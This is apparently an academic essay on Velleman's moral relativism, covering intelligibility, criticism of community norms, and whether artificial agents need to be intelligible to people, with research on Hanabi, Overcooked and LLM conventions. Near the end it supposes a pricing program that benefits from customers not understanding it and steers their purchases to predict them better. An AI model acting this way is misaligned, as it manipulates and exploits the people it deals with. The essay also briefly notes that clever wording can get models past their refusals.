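Suppose Hugo is a landlord everyone knows to be mean. He argues over every bill, evicts tenants as soon as they fall behind, and thinks people who give money away are fools. Yet every winter he lets one elderly tenant off her rent. Neither he nor his neighbours can work out why.

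Hugo could end the puzzle by demanding the rent. This would surprise nobody and fit everything he believes about money. If he started forgiving other tenants as well, his neighbours would suspect a trick, and he would have even more behaviour that he couldn't explain.

Simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose Hugo has nine mean habits and one kind habit in dealing with people, and every kind habit clashes with every mean one. He then has 9 × 1 = 9 clashes. Giving up the kind habit would leave him with none, but replacing a mean habit with a kind one would raise the number to 8 × 2 = 16.

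| Kind habits | Mean habits | Clashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 (Hugo now) | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A thoroughly generous Hugo would be as easy to understand as a thoroughly mean one. He can become thoroughly mean by changing one habit, but if he became generous one habit at a time, he would be harder to understand than he is now until he had changed eight. Real habits differ in importance and often change together, so a sudden conversion might avoid much of the confusion.

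One reply is that vices tend to conflict with other things people want. Laziness, for example, can frustrate a person's ambitions, and she might make more sense to herself if she overcame it. Rees observes that this assumes she can't abandon her ambitions instead, or would make less sense to herself if she did. But a lazy person who wants to write a novel can give up that ambition.

Hugo's meanness may make him lonely, and Velleman could say that people can't give up the desire for company as they can the desire to write a novel. This may give Hugo some reason to change, but it doesn't give one to a charming swindler, whose vice brings him plenty of company.

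Another reply is that people can make sense of reform. Communities have scenarios for it, such as confessing, apologising and making amends. If Hugo nearly died and then forgave all his tenants, he and his neighbours would probably understand the change.

But making sense isn't enough on its own, as Velleman recognises in the *Symposium on How We Get Along*, so Hugo would need some other motive to go through with it. People also understand how someone can be corrupted, so having a familiar story does not favour improvement over decline.

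Velleman's best reply is to admit that intelligibility may favour vice in cases like Hugo's. He holds that practical reasoning favours morality on the whole but doesn't guarantee it. The pressure to make sense acts on all of a person's attitudes together, and on a whole community over a long time. His claim that coordination favours mutual benefit is also about what communities converge on, so a few mean landlords don't refute it. Rees would need more than one example to show that people like Hugo are common enough to cancel out this tendency.

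Anyone who gives this reply can keep the modest claim of the 2009 book, but must concede a great deal about Hugo. People often fail to do what they have moral reason to do because some other motive is stronger. Hugo's case is worse, because the motive that Velleman thinks gives moral reasons their force is itself a motive for charging the old woman rent.

The later book seems better able to give Hugo a reason for mercy, since it bases his reasons on his community's attitudes and not on his own character. If his neighbours admire generosity, his tenant's poverty is a reason for mercy, whatever he is like. But the neighbours already know how mean he is and can easily interpret him, so the need to be understood gives him hardly any motive to share their admiration. Velleman allows exceptions as long as they are rare, and a community can easily get used to one mean landlord. Velleman also says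 that a morality makes inexorable demands, but Hugo seems able to escape this one by being predictably mean.

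## Criticising a group's norms from inside and outside

Hugo's neighbours can at least say that he falls short of what people in their town admire. It is less clear how anyone could criticise the town's own customs if they are bad, because Velleman thinks people's reasons depend on the customs they live by. Velleman still holds that communities can have reasons to reform, and even that some ways of life are more advanced than others.

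### Dissent from within

In the town that admires the rich, a dissenter would eventually have to appeal to attitudes that were "somehow ordinary" there to justify himself. This still leaves room for criticism, because a community's customs can conflict. Suppose Ines, a valley trader, objects to the custom that gives hill traders 7 of every 10. She points out that hill and valley people split the catch equally when they fish together, and that both groups despise anyone who takes more than they worked for. Hill traders who share those attitudes would find it hard to explain why the market should be different.

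Reformers often argue this way, but a conflict between two customs doesn't determine which one to give up. The traders could also become consistent by giving hill people 70% of the fish. If everybody believed hill people were superior, this might even fit better with their other attitudes.

Ines may also have to argue about which attitudes are ordinary. Velleman writes as though everyone belonged to one clearly defined community, though a note in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* acknowledges that this is a false but helpful idealization. In *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, Sodoma (2019) thinks such simplifications cause problems for relativists. She draws on Michele Moody-Adams, who argues that no culture has a single insider's view, since people of different sex, age, wealth or authority see the same customs differently. As a student, the linguist Edward Sapir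 was shocked to find the remark "Two Crows denies this" in an ethnography of the Omaha people. Two Crows was also an Omaha, and as good an authority as the people he contradicted.

Such differences give dissenters more grounds for criticism, since an attitude that seems eccentric to the elders may be ordinary among young women. But Velleman would then have to say whose attitudes determine what counts as a reason. If he goes by the attitudes of the most prominent members, he risks siding with the privileged, as Sodoma warns. If he treats every group with its own ordinary attitudes as a separate community, the elders and the young women have different reasons, and neither group can show that the other is mistaken.

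### The conservative consequence

Hazlett points out that Velleman's 2009 book has conservative implications. On Velleman's account, practical reasoning never requires people to change in ways that wouldn't make sense given how they now see themselves. On this account, people who can't make honest sense of themselves without traditional gender roles should keep those roles. The same seems to apply to a committed racist who can find no intelligible way to drink from the same fountain as people she despises. Hazlett leaves open whether this counts against the view.

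Velleman thinks existing roles can be criticised. According to Sodoma, he regards it as rational progress when societies drop distinctions among people that they can do without, because simpler explanations provide more understanding. Suppose a society has four castes, and the way a shopkeeper serves a customer depends on the caste of each. People may then have to learn 4 × 4 = 16 versions of buying bread, but only one if caste stops mattering in shops.

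A distinction is dispensable only if people can live without it and still be authentic, which for Velleman means acting on a true conception of themselves. He thinks people can find this out only by trying, in what John Stuart Mill called experiments in living. A couple who stopped dividing the housework by sex might understand each other better after a year, or might still feel they were playing parts.

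The results of such experiments can be hard to interpret. If a man can't make sense of himself when his wife earns more than he does, this seems to count in favour of the old roles, but her relief at escaping them counts against them, and it is unclear how to weigh the two. The people who find a new arrangement hardest to understand may also be those who benefited most from the old one.

Velleman also appeals to what he calls an "initial period of inauthentic pretense". Acting on a false picture of yourself is normally a failure of practical reasoning, but you may come to fit the picture, like the children who became less inclined to litter after hearing that they were tidy. Hazlett's racist might use the shared fountain while feeling like an impostor, and keep using it until it felt normal. She could have a reason to try this if her contempt already clashed with another of her beliefs, such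 as the belief that people deserve respect for how they behave.

But the racist might see that she would make more sense if she changed, and still find no way of changing that makes sense to her now. Velleman calls this a "rational dead-end". He also thinks, as Sodoma explains, that someone moved by an ideal may act somewhat irrationally to become more rational in the long run. That could let the racist change, but only if she can see that she would make more sense by doing so. If her prejudices fit everything else she believes, Hazlett's objection stands.

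The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whom Sodoma quotes, noticed that the arguments against duelling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery were well known long before these practices ended. This partly supports Velleman, since it suggests that reform takes more than a good argument. People may also need a new way of living that they can make sense of. But if the arguments were already good, people had reason to stop before their communities' attitudes changed. Velleman can agree only if the arguments appealed to something those communities already cared about.

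### Two Russian words for lying

Critics from another community face a further difficulty if Velleman is right that communities differ in their doables, the actions there are to do. He claims that people can disagree about what one may do only if they agree about what there is to do. Russian and English illustrate a difference in doables, since Russian has two words for what English speakers call lying. *Lozh* is an outright lie. *Vranyo* is roughly a credible but untrue statement that the speaker doesn't intend anyone to believe, though the audience is supposed to pretend to believe it. Kauppinen suggests the announcement of a five-year plan's glorious results as an example of *vranyo*.

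Velleman infers that if English speakers don't have vranyo, then Russians don't quite have lying, since the English concept covers both vranyo and other lies. An English speaker who says that lying is wrong would therefore not contradict a Russian who sees nothing wrong with vranyo.

In reply, Kauppinen suggests that a Russian speaker can still intentionally mislead someone for gain. A universalist, who believes that some moral norms apply to everyone, can object to this whatever people call it. The objection wouldn't apply to harmless vranyo, and might not apply to some cases of lozh. Velleman also says that his argument doesn't assume that different communities' concepts are incommensurable, so Kauppinen thinks it should be possible to work out where the two sides disagree.

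Kauppinen seems right, because people can judge an action under a description the agent never used. If Olga tells a foreigner that a lame horse is sound and sells it to him, he can complain that she cheated him even if he doesn't know how Russian speakers classify what she said. Velleman's claim is more plausible for actions that depend on a local practice. If the Ilongot had no promises in the English sense, the friends who failed to meet Rosaldo hadn't broken one. But she could still have criticised them for leaving her waiting.

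### Whether the two sides disagree

Velleman holds that two groups with different norms do not dispute the truth of any statement, even when they are talking about the same action. In his main example, the Kikuyu consider it permissible to practise female genital cutting (which he calls female circumcision), and the Mbuti consider it wrong. Each people is talking about what is wrong for its own members, so both may be speaking the truth. They disagree only about the practical question of how to treat young women.

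Sodoma (2021) objects in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that moral disagreements seem to give people reason to reconsider their views. If five friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $43 while another gets $45, both should check their sums. An argument about whether it is wrong to eat animals also seems to call for some rethinking, even if the other person comes from far away.

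She suggests that in such arguments people are negotiating how to use a word. Two people making chili may agree exactly on how hot it is and still argue about whether it is "spicy", because they have to settle how hot to make it. Similarly, people from different communities may be negotiating which standards "wrong" should refer to. Moral words have a function, and some standards may serve it better than others, so one side can be mistaken. Neither side is mistaken if both sets of standards serve that function equally well.

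Sodoma finds some support in experiments that Sarkissian and colleagues published in 2011. They told students that a classmate and another judge disagreed about a serious wrong, and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that at least one of the two must be mistaken. The average answer was 4.4 when the other judge belonged to an isolated warrior tribe, and 3.2 when the other judge was an extraterrestrial whose main goal was to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Sodoma thinks these middling answers fit her view that such disagreements sometimes involve a mistake and sometimes don't, though she recognises that the students may have had no clear opinion.

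Her proposal gives relativists a way to say that people in different communities really disagree. But for Velleman, shared norms serve to help people interpret one another. So when parents argue about whether to cut a girl, the best answer would depend on which use of "wrong" makes people easier to understand, while the parents themselves are worried about what will happen to her.

### Universal and ubiquitous norms

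To say that one community's standards serve this function better than another's, Velleman needs a measure that applies to both. He seems to have ruled this out by denying that there are universal norms, which would hold independently of any community's point of view. He therefore borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's distinction between universal norms and ubiquitous ones, which hold separately within every community's point of view. If every country happened to require drivers to have a licence, the requirement would be ubiquitous but not universal, because there would still be no world law about driving.

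| Kind of norm | Where it holds | Example | Velleman's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Independently of every community's point of view | A ban on torture that would bind people even if no community recognised it | There are none |
| Ubiquitous | Separately within every community's point of view | The incest taboo, as people usually think of it | Moral norms could be ubiquitous, but none has to be |
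| Necessarily ubiquitous | Within every community's point of view, and not by accident | Charity and generosity in interpretation | No moral norms are of this kind |

Velleman holds that charity and generosity must exist in every community, because a community has reasons only if its members are drawn to understand one another. A group without charity and generosity would have no shared reasons. But people could understand one another without, for example, a rule against theft.

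A necessarily ubiquitous norm must hold everywhere but, unlike a universal norm, doesn't bind everyone. Suppose Greta has no wish to deal with other people as persons. A universal norm would still bind her, but a necessarily ubiquitous one wouldn't, because it depends on a drive that she lacks.

### What makes a way of life more advanced

Since every community needs mutual interpretability, Velleman uses it to compare them. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he asks how well a community's members have converged on reasons for acting and feeling, and how well those reasons help them understand themselves as human beings. A way of life that does better by these measures is more advanced, and not just in somebody's opinion. He expects this to shock other relativists, but he insists that the comparison isn't moral, since it doesn't measure how close communities come to a correct morality.

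Velleman also warns philosophers that they can't make these comparisons from their desks, because the differences are usually too subtle. People have to live in a community and try daily to understand others there. He recommends that when people who live differently meet, each side explain how it understands itself and listen to the other. Both should then go home and see whether anything they learned would help them make better sense of themselves by living differently.

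This gives outsiders very little to say to a Kikuyu mother. Even if a Western way of life were more advanced, Velleman says, it could not give her a reason to leave her daughter uncut, because her reasons depend on her own way of life. A visitor can look for something in that way of life that counts against the practice and point it out to her. Velleman thinks the visitor can be optimistic about finding it, but must accept that it may not be there.

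Kauppinen remarks that a universalist would also deny that the Western way of life gives the Kikuyu a reason to change, and would say that the girls' suffering does. Velleman can agree that their pain counts, since he thinks people everywhere can't help disliking pain. But the Kikuyu may think that something else, such as a girl's entry into adult life, matters more. Velleman can't say that they give her pain too little weight unless doing so conflicts with other things they value.

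He also denies that reform would make communities alike. A whole community has reason to change only if its circumstances make the change intelligible to its members, and what they find intelligible depends on how they already live. Suppose young people in two towns can't understand how their elders settle disputes. Different ways of fixing this might suit each town. In one, where elders have always spoken in public, it might make sense for them to start explaining their verdicts. In the other, where families have always bargained in private, it might make sense to let young people join the bargaining.

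This dependence on the starting point can also trap a community, as people in the greeting game could be stuck with the worse greeting. A whole community might see a more intelligible way of life but have no intelligible way to reach it. Velleman says in a note that revolutionary change is a separate matter, and refers readers to his work on how ideals motivate people.

### Whether interpretability is enough

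Sarkissian ends his article with an imaginary conversation in which Confucius questions Velleman's standard. Confucius agrees that some ways of life are better than others, but points out that people need to understand one another because they are driven to live together. A successful way of life should therefore let them keep living together despite their disagreements, which is what Confucius means by harmony. The *Analects* distinguishes harmony from conformity. The noble person harmonises without merely conforming, while the petty person conforms without harmonising.

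The standards of interpretability and harmony can give different results. For example, people in one village might disagree about many things but hold festivals together and hear each other's complaints, while in a second village anyone with unusual opinions soon moves away. The first village does better on harmony, but the second may do better on interpretability, since everyone who remains is alike and there are fewer possible readings of each person.

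Sarkissian's Velleman replies that only some cultures make harmony a core value, while people elsewhere may prefer self-expression. Confucius answers that if people feel alienated and stop maintaining their shared practices, the drive that gives their norms force will wither. This answer is good against the later book, where Velleman derives the need for interpretability from sociality. It is less effective against the 2009 book, where people try to make sense to others because they want to make sense to themselves.

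Adding harmony would also make it harder for Velleman to keep his standard free of morality. A market where valley traders quietly accept 3 out of 10 might look harmonious. Sarkissian says that harmony should ideally not be imposed, and that each person's point of view should contribute to the whole. These conditions would give the valley traders grounds for complaint, but they come close to requiring fairness, which Velleman hoped to explain without assuming it.

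### Habermas and claims that reach beyond a community

Other philosophers have tried to show that some norms hold for everyone. Habermas started from what people do when they speak. If an Mbuti woman tells a Kikuyu mother that cutting girls is wrong, she implies that she could defend the claim to anyone, including the mother, and isn't just reporting an Mbuti custom. Habermas concluded that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion free of coercion.

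This lets outsiders contribute by presenting an argument and asking whether the people affected could accept it. It also allows criticism of customs that everybody understands. The valley traders know what the hill traders will ask for, but they would probably not accept the custom in a free discussion. The people whose village the rowers were on their way to rob would probably not accept the rowers' custom either.

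A weakness of this argument is that people may be wrong when they speak as though their claims held for everyone. Those who accused their neighbours of witchcraft also thought they were stating facts that anyone should accept. Kauppinen, who is sympathetic to Habermas, recognises that appealing to how people justify themselves doesn't refute relativism.

He also says that people hope to convince anyone who is reasonable, a group that might exclude most of their own community. Someone then has to decide who is reasonable. If the critic decides, the Kikuyu mother may suspect that "reasonable" just means willing to agree with the critic's community.

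### Walden and the authority of interpreters

Walden tries to find universal norms in agency itself. In a 2012 paper, he calls agency an "interactive kind" and argues that this commits agents to negotiating what agency is. Velleman would let the Sherpas and Kant keep their different conceptions of what it takes to make behaviour one's own doing, but if Walden is right, no community can settle that question by itself. Walden identifies the negotiation with the lawmaking in Kant's Realm of Ends, an ideal community whose members make only laws that all can freely adopt.

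His 2018 article begins instead with the claim that every agent must be interpretable in principle. Agents who reflect on their reasons must consider what makes their actions possible. A man who goes to a baseball game intending to umpire it from the stands hasn't done so. Some conditions on action are brute facts, such as the weight of the moon. Others depend on a practice and the people with authority in it, just as whether a player is out depends on the umpire.

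Walden thinks interpretability is of the second kind. He compares it to a children's game of make-believe, in which what counts as pretending to dig a grave depends on how the other players can interpret it. A hot-headed player may see threats everywhere, so his opinion isn't final, but the others can't ignore him altogether. Likewise, an agent must recognise that other people have the authority to say whether she makes sense.

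Respecting people as interpreters seems to fall well short of morality. Walden imagines robbing a man called Felix. The robbery is intelligible, so the robber could respect Felix as an interpreter and still take his money. Walden replies that people have no separate faculty for interpretation. Felix interprets others with his general ability to reason, and his judgments about what makes sense are connected to his judgments about right and wrong. The robber therefore can't accept Felix's authority to judge what makes sense while dismissing his authority to judge that the robbery wrongs him.

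That step is doubtful. An umpire uses his general intelligence to judge pitches, but a batter who accepts his calls needn't defer to his opinions about taxes. Walden would say that an umpire's views on taxes have no bearing on strikes, whereas moral judgments affect what people find intelligible. We struggle to make sense of extreme evil, for example. But Walden accepts that this connection is weaker than the one between two moral judgments, and that a wrong can be perfectly intelligible. The connection therefore seems too weak to give Felix full authority over moral questions.

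If the argument works, it provides much of what is missing from Velleman's account. Felix's objection would give the robber a reason even if they belonged to different communities and Felix were of no use to him. The Kikuyu mother would likewise have to take account of objections from her daughter and from foreigners.

Walden doesn't say how much weight such objections should have, and allows that other reasons might defeat them. He also notes that the argument currently covers only creatures that can reason, which seems to exclude most animals, young children and some adults with cognitive disabilities. He hopes to extend it to them. Unless he does, a girl too young to reason about her treatment would have no claim of her own under the argument, however much the cutting hurt her.

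## Whether an artificial agent would need to be intelligible to people

Greta did not want to deal with other people as persons, but she was human. She could feel pain, and she had learned to talk and bake from other people. An artificial agent might have much less in common with the people around it. Velleman's argument applies to such an agent only if it meets several conditions that he can take for granted in people, the first being that it acts at all.

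### Optimisers and norms

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents as systems that pursue increasingly complex goals across several domains with limited outside control. They do not require these systems to have humanlike mental states. A robot can navigate a room and count as an agent without having anything like a person's beliefs about it.

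By Velleman's stricter standard, the robot acts only if an aim of making sense guides what it does. Otherwise its movements are like the reflex of catching a falling glass, which has a goal but isn't fully an action.

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that today's large language models can't be agents because they can't respond to norms. The argument concerns models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences and gives each answer a single score, and training adjusts the first model to score higher.

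Sarma thinks an agent needs two abilities to respond to norms. It must refuse to trade away some boundaries, whatever it would gain, and it must stop when it is about to cross one, without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. According to Sarma, a system that maximizes a single score can't do either. If accuracy adds 100 points to an answer's score and pleasing the user can add 101, the system will give up accuracy. It also never really stops, because it only switches to whatever scores best. Sarma concludes that making such systems larger or more capable can't help.

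One objection is that natural selection is also a kind of optimisation, and it produced human beings. Sarma replies that evolution left people with mechanisms that operate whether or not they aid reproduction in a given case. Hunger, for example, makes people eat even when the meal won't help them have children.

But something similar seems true of language models. The score shapes a model during training, and the finished model doesn't normally use it. When the model answers a question, it calculates which words are likely to come next, using the connections that training left behind. Whether those connections include anything that works as a boundary depends on the particular model, and we can't tell just from knowing that a score shaped it.

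Sarma points out that cleverly worded requests can get models to do what they normally refuse, which suggests that models have strong preferences rather than boundaries. But people also give way to flattery and bribes. Sarma treats a person's failure as a lapse that the person could have resisted, but takes a model's failure as a sign that it couldn't resist. The failures alone don't justify treating the two cases differently.

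Velleman's agents would probably fail Sarma's test. Other motives can outweigh their drive toward self-understanding, and choosing whichever action makes the most sense is a kind of maximising. If maximising were incompatible with agency, Velleman would be wrong about humans too.

This allows for an artificial agent in Velleman's sense but doesn't show that one exists. He allows the aim to be unconscious, so it could consist in how a system regulates its behaviour. Suppose a program that tidies a computer's files notices that it is deleting photographs and can't explain why. If it stopped for that reason, it would resemble the person whose tears taper off because they can't think of anything to cry about. If it carried on, it would seem to lack the aim. Velleman would then have to say that it had no reasons for acting, as he would of Enoch's shmagent, even though it had deleted the photographs.

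### Company or results

The argument from sociality depends on a different motive, the desire for company. Someone could perhaps build a machine with that desire, but most designers want results, such as delivered parcels or correct answers. A person who fails the social Turing test loses their standing as a person among others, whereas a delivery robot that people find too weird to bother with can still make its deliveries, provided they let it past.

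An agent designed only to get results may still have reason to follow customs that seem pointless. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá people of Brazil. Awá men smoke every part of an arrow, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. They also carry far more arrows than they need. In one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows on nine foraging trips, and the men used nine of those arrows.

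A system whose only goal was hunting would drop most of this. But the ethnographers also met a man who made extremely long arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The other Awá mocked him, and he was the only man who didn't socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues call such customs "silly rules", meaning that nobody suffers a direct material loss when someone breaks one. They don't mean that the rules are silly to the people who follow them. In their model, group members benefit from important rules only if enough of the others are willing to punish violations. Silly rules give everybody more chances to see who is willing.

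Suppose that belonging to a group is worthwhile if more than half its members punish violations, and that 60% of them do. Someone who judges by ten encounters has about a 17% chance of meeting fewer than five punishers and getting the wrong impression. If four-fifths of encounters involve silly rules, that person will have 50 encounters in the time it takes to have ten important ones. The chance that fewer than half of those 50 people are punishers is only about 6%.

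In simulations with 100 agents per group, groups with many silly rules that were easy to follow were better at surviving when members wrongly believed there were too few punishers. They also broke up faster when there really were too few. When showing a willingness to punish was more burdensome, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applied this idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error. In a related 2022 study, Raphael Köster and colleagues had such agents forage for berries, including a poisonous kind that took time to do harm. The agents learned to enforce and obey a taboo on the poisonous berries faster when a harmless kind was also taboo.

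These agents have no interest in company, but they benefit from arbitrary rules because the rules make it easier to learn what others will do or what they themselves must not do. An arrow-making system might therefore have reason to smoke the feathers if the Awá would otherwise doubt its reliability in more important matters. This reason would last only while the system needed their cooperation, and they would need to be able to predict its behaviour, not understand it as a person.

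### Agents trained with copies of themselves

In a note to *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman says that your community consists of the people you need to interact with, who therefore have to recognise you as someone to interact with. He is thinking of human beings, but if the same test is applied to machines, artificial agents that dealt mainly with one another would form a community that did not include people.

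Research on cooperative games shows how this could happen. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They exchange a limited number of hints about colours and numbers and try to play the cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25. Researchers often train an agent for such games through self-play, in which it plays repeatedly with copies of itself.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that agents trained in this way averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from separate training runs of the same method. In one pair, the first agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

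Like communities that have never met, each pair of agents had its own convention for giving hints. Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so that a private code based on particular colours would be useless. With this method, called other-play, and an extra training task of judging which cards were playable, agents from separate runs averaged a score of 22.07.

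They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Yet this self-play agent could coordinate with unfamiliar partners if they had been trained the same way. It had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training.

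Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found a similar problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen and make and serve onion soup. In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so when a human partner filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In another, where the cooks moved around a ring, the agents usually expected everyone to move in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

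Sixty people each played with one of three kinds of agent. People did better overall with the kind trained alongside a model of human play than with either kind trained only alongside other agents, though the difference was smaller than in simulations. Carroll and colleagues suspect it was smaller because people worked out how their strange partners behaved and adjusted to them.

More varied training helps but doesn't remove the problem. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents separately by self-play in many different kitchens, and the agents still developed different habits. When standing below a pot with an onion in hand, some usually moved left and others usually turned to the pot.

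Agents can also come to rely on one another for more than the rules of a game require. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured this in Hanabi by calculating how likely each card was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. On that basis, 31.4% of the cards should have failed in 425 games between people on a website, but only 5.3% did. The players evidently used hints to convey more than their literal content. The website's community publishes a system of conventions, so these players were probably better at this than casual players.

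Pairs of simple rule-based agents showed no such advantage. Their predicted failure rate was 8.0% and their actual rate was 8.6%. But agents trained to interpret each other's choices through several levels of reasoning did almost as well as the people. At the highest level, their predicted failure rate was 24.1% and their actual rate was 2.4%.

Artificial agents can therefore reach something like the third step of Velleman's argument without the first two. Training rewards them for points, and that alone leads them to converge on ways of acting that their partners can interpret. They need no wish to make sense to themselves or to have company. Morton would expect this, but it doesn't show that human customs began in the same way.

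Velleman could say that Hanabi agents don't deal with each other as persons and so don't have mores. But if later agents met his conditions, he would have to accept that their mores gave them reasons. People would then be like anthropologists in a town whose customs they didn't share. The townspeople's need to understand one another would give them no reason to change those customs for the visitors.

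### Pain and onions

A machine need not share the likes and dislikes that limit what people can converge on, such as the dislike of pain, separation or the dark, and it need not get tired. Two machines in Hume's rowing boat might settle on a pace that no person could keep up. A machine rowing with a person would have to slow down, but only while it had a human partner.

Even a trivial difference in tastes can disrupt cooperation. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents trained to earn as many points as possible learn to make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might reasonably collect only tomatoes. When a person did this, an agent trained with a varied group of point-seeking partners spoiled the person's soup.

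Most people would have quickly guessed what the cook was trying to do. The agent had only met partners who wanted what it wanted, so Velleman's charity would have misled it. To interpret people as well as they interpret each other, a machine has to learn about tastes it doesn't have. It could learn about them without acquiring them, as a chef who hates coriander can learn to please customers who love it. It would then understand people's reasons for avoiding pain, but nothing in its own nature would stop it from converging with other machines on a custom that caused pain.

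### What language models inherit from people

Language models are a harder case than Hanabi agents because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They have descriptions of most of the doables people have written about, such as promising, apologising and visiting a restaurant, so an agent built on a language model doesn't have to invent its own way of greeting people.

Language models are also trained to do something like what Velleman's self-improvising actor does. To predict how a story continues, a model has to work out what would fit the character and the situation. When it writes its own side of a conversation, it likewise produces text that fits what it has already said. This favours staying in character, and the characters come from people. But a continuation can be likely without making much sense, like the clerk's habit of rejecting late forms. The comparison helps explain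 how a model could come to have Velleman's aim, but it doesn't show that any model has it.

Shared writing can also give models a shared sense of what is obvious. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and win only if they choose the same one. A match on any of nine levers scores 1, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. If the levers have no labels, the strangers should choose the tenth, because if each picks one of the other nine at random, they will match only one time in nine. If the levers have labels, people may do better by using what they have in common, for example by both choosing a lever marked "A".

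Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language models play a naming game much like the one Baronchelli and Centola had used with people, and gave each model a record of its earlier rounds. The groups settled on shared names, as the human groups had. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that when the models could choose any letter of the alphabet, they tended to choose A even before they had played with anyone, and the groups settled on A.

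With only two names to choose from, the results were often one-sided:

| Available names | Name that won most often | Groups in which it won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

The winner in each pair comes earlier in the alphabet. Four pairs are too few to show that alphabetical order is the reason, and a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one between F and J more than a quarter of the time. But if alphabetical order did influence the models, they were coordinating using a convention people invented, and a person could guess the outcome.

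A convention that starts this way is easier for outsiders to learn than the Hanabi agents' private codes. It is also less of a convention in Lewis's sense, since if every model would have chosen A anyway, none chose it because the others did.

An agent might know a great many human customs without being able to join a community and learn its customs. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested this ability to learn by giving small groups of language models made-up norms, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer had to answer hard multiple-choice questions and could do better by discussing them with the group, but if its message broke the norm, the others answered only "No response." The newcomer was in much the same position as a person whose neighbours find them too strange to talk to, except that it lost help with the questions rather than company.

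A newcomer with only a record of its last ten discussions rarely picked up the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. It did much better when a second model edited its messages to fit the group. But when individual members also had odd habits that nobody enforced, those habits also appeared in the newcomer's messages.

Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a drawback. They limited messages to 200 words and gave some members wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the models' messages mostly kept including the wordy habits, which left less room for the answer and the norm. With the strongest of the editing models, accuracy and adherence to the norm each fell by more than half.

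The newcomer was a small model, and more capable ones may be better at telling rules from habits. Still, the experiment suggests that a system can seem ordinary to people because it has learned customs they wrote down, yet have trouble in a workplace or family with unwritten customs.

### Understanding people without being understood

Velleman's drive toward sociality requires people both to interpret others and to be interpretable, but for many practical purposes one of these is enough. If a robot meets you in a corridor and can predict that you will pass on the left, it can move to the other side even if you know nothing about it.

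*The Convention Gap* shows that the two abilities can also be separated in the other direction. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games of Hanabi in which 228 people had played with one of three rule-based agents. An agent called Intentional chose its hints according to what it wanted the person to do, but took the person's hints literally. Full chose its hints in the same way and also read further meaning into the person's hints, while Outer did neither.

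| AI partner | Chooses hints to suggest an action | Looks for suggestions in the person's hints | People's expected failures | People's actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | No | No | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Intentional | Yes | No | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 38.5% | 14.4% |

The expected failures are the ones we would predict from the literal content of the hints. People made far fewer mistakes with the two agents that chose hints based on an intended action. The same people generally did better with these agents than with Outer, so the difference wasn't only due to who played with which agent. The average score was much higher with Intentional than with Outer, at 12.1 against 2.9, when games lost through three mistakes counted as zero. People could easily understand Intentional, although it did little to interpret their behavior.

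An agent can also do most of the understanding itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a new agent to cooperate with their separately trained agents. These partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them. It also practised predicting what would happen next in the kitchen, which is easier for an agent that can anticipate its partner's actions. Its internal state came to reflect how skilled its partner was.

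This agent scored higher with 73 human players than five earlier kinds of agent did, in kitchens it had never trained in. The players also rated it the most adaptable and found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. A player can appreciate these qualities without knowing why the agent acts as it does.

When a person and a machine cooperate to make soup, both benefit if the machine understands the person. When their interests conflict, the machine may do better if people don't understand it. For example, a program that bargains over prices for a seller might learn how much each customer will pay, while customers who understood the program could learn when to hold out. A human swindler has to make some sense to the victim, even if the victim misunderstands him, but the program may only have to show a price.

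An artificial agent could make people easier for it to interpret. Mindshaping does the same in human communities, but there the members also learn to interpret one another. If a program steered its customers toward the same few products, it could predict their purchases more easily, but the customers would know no more about the program than before.

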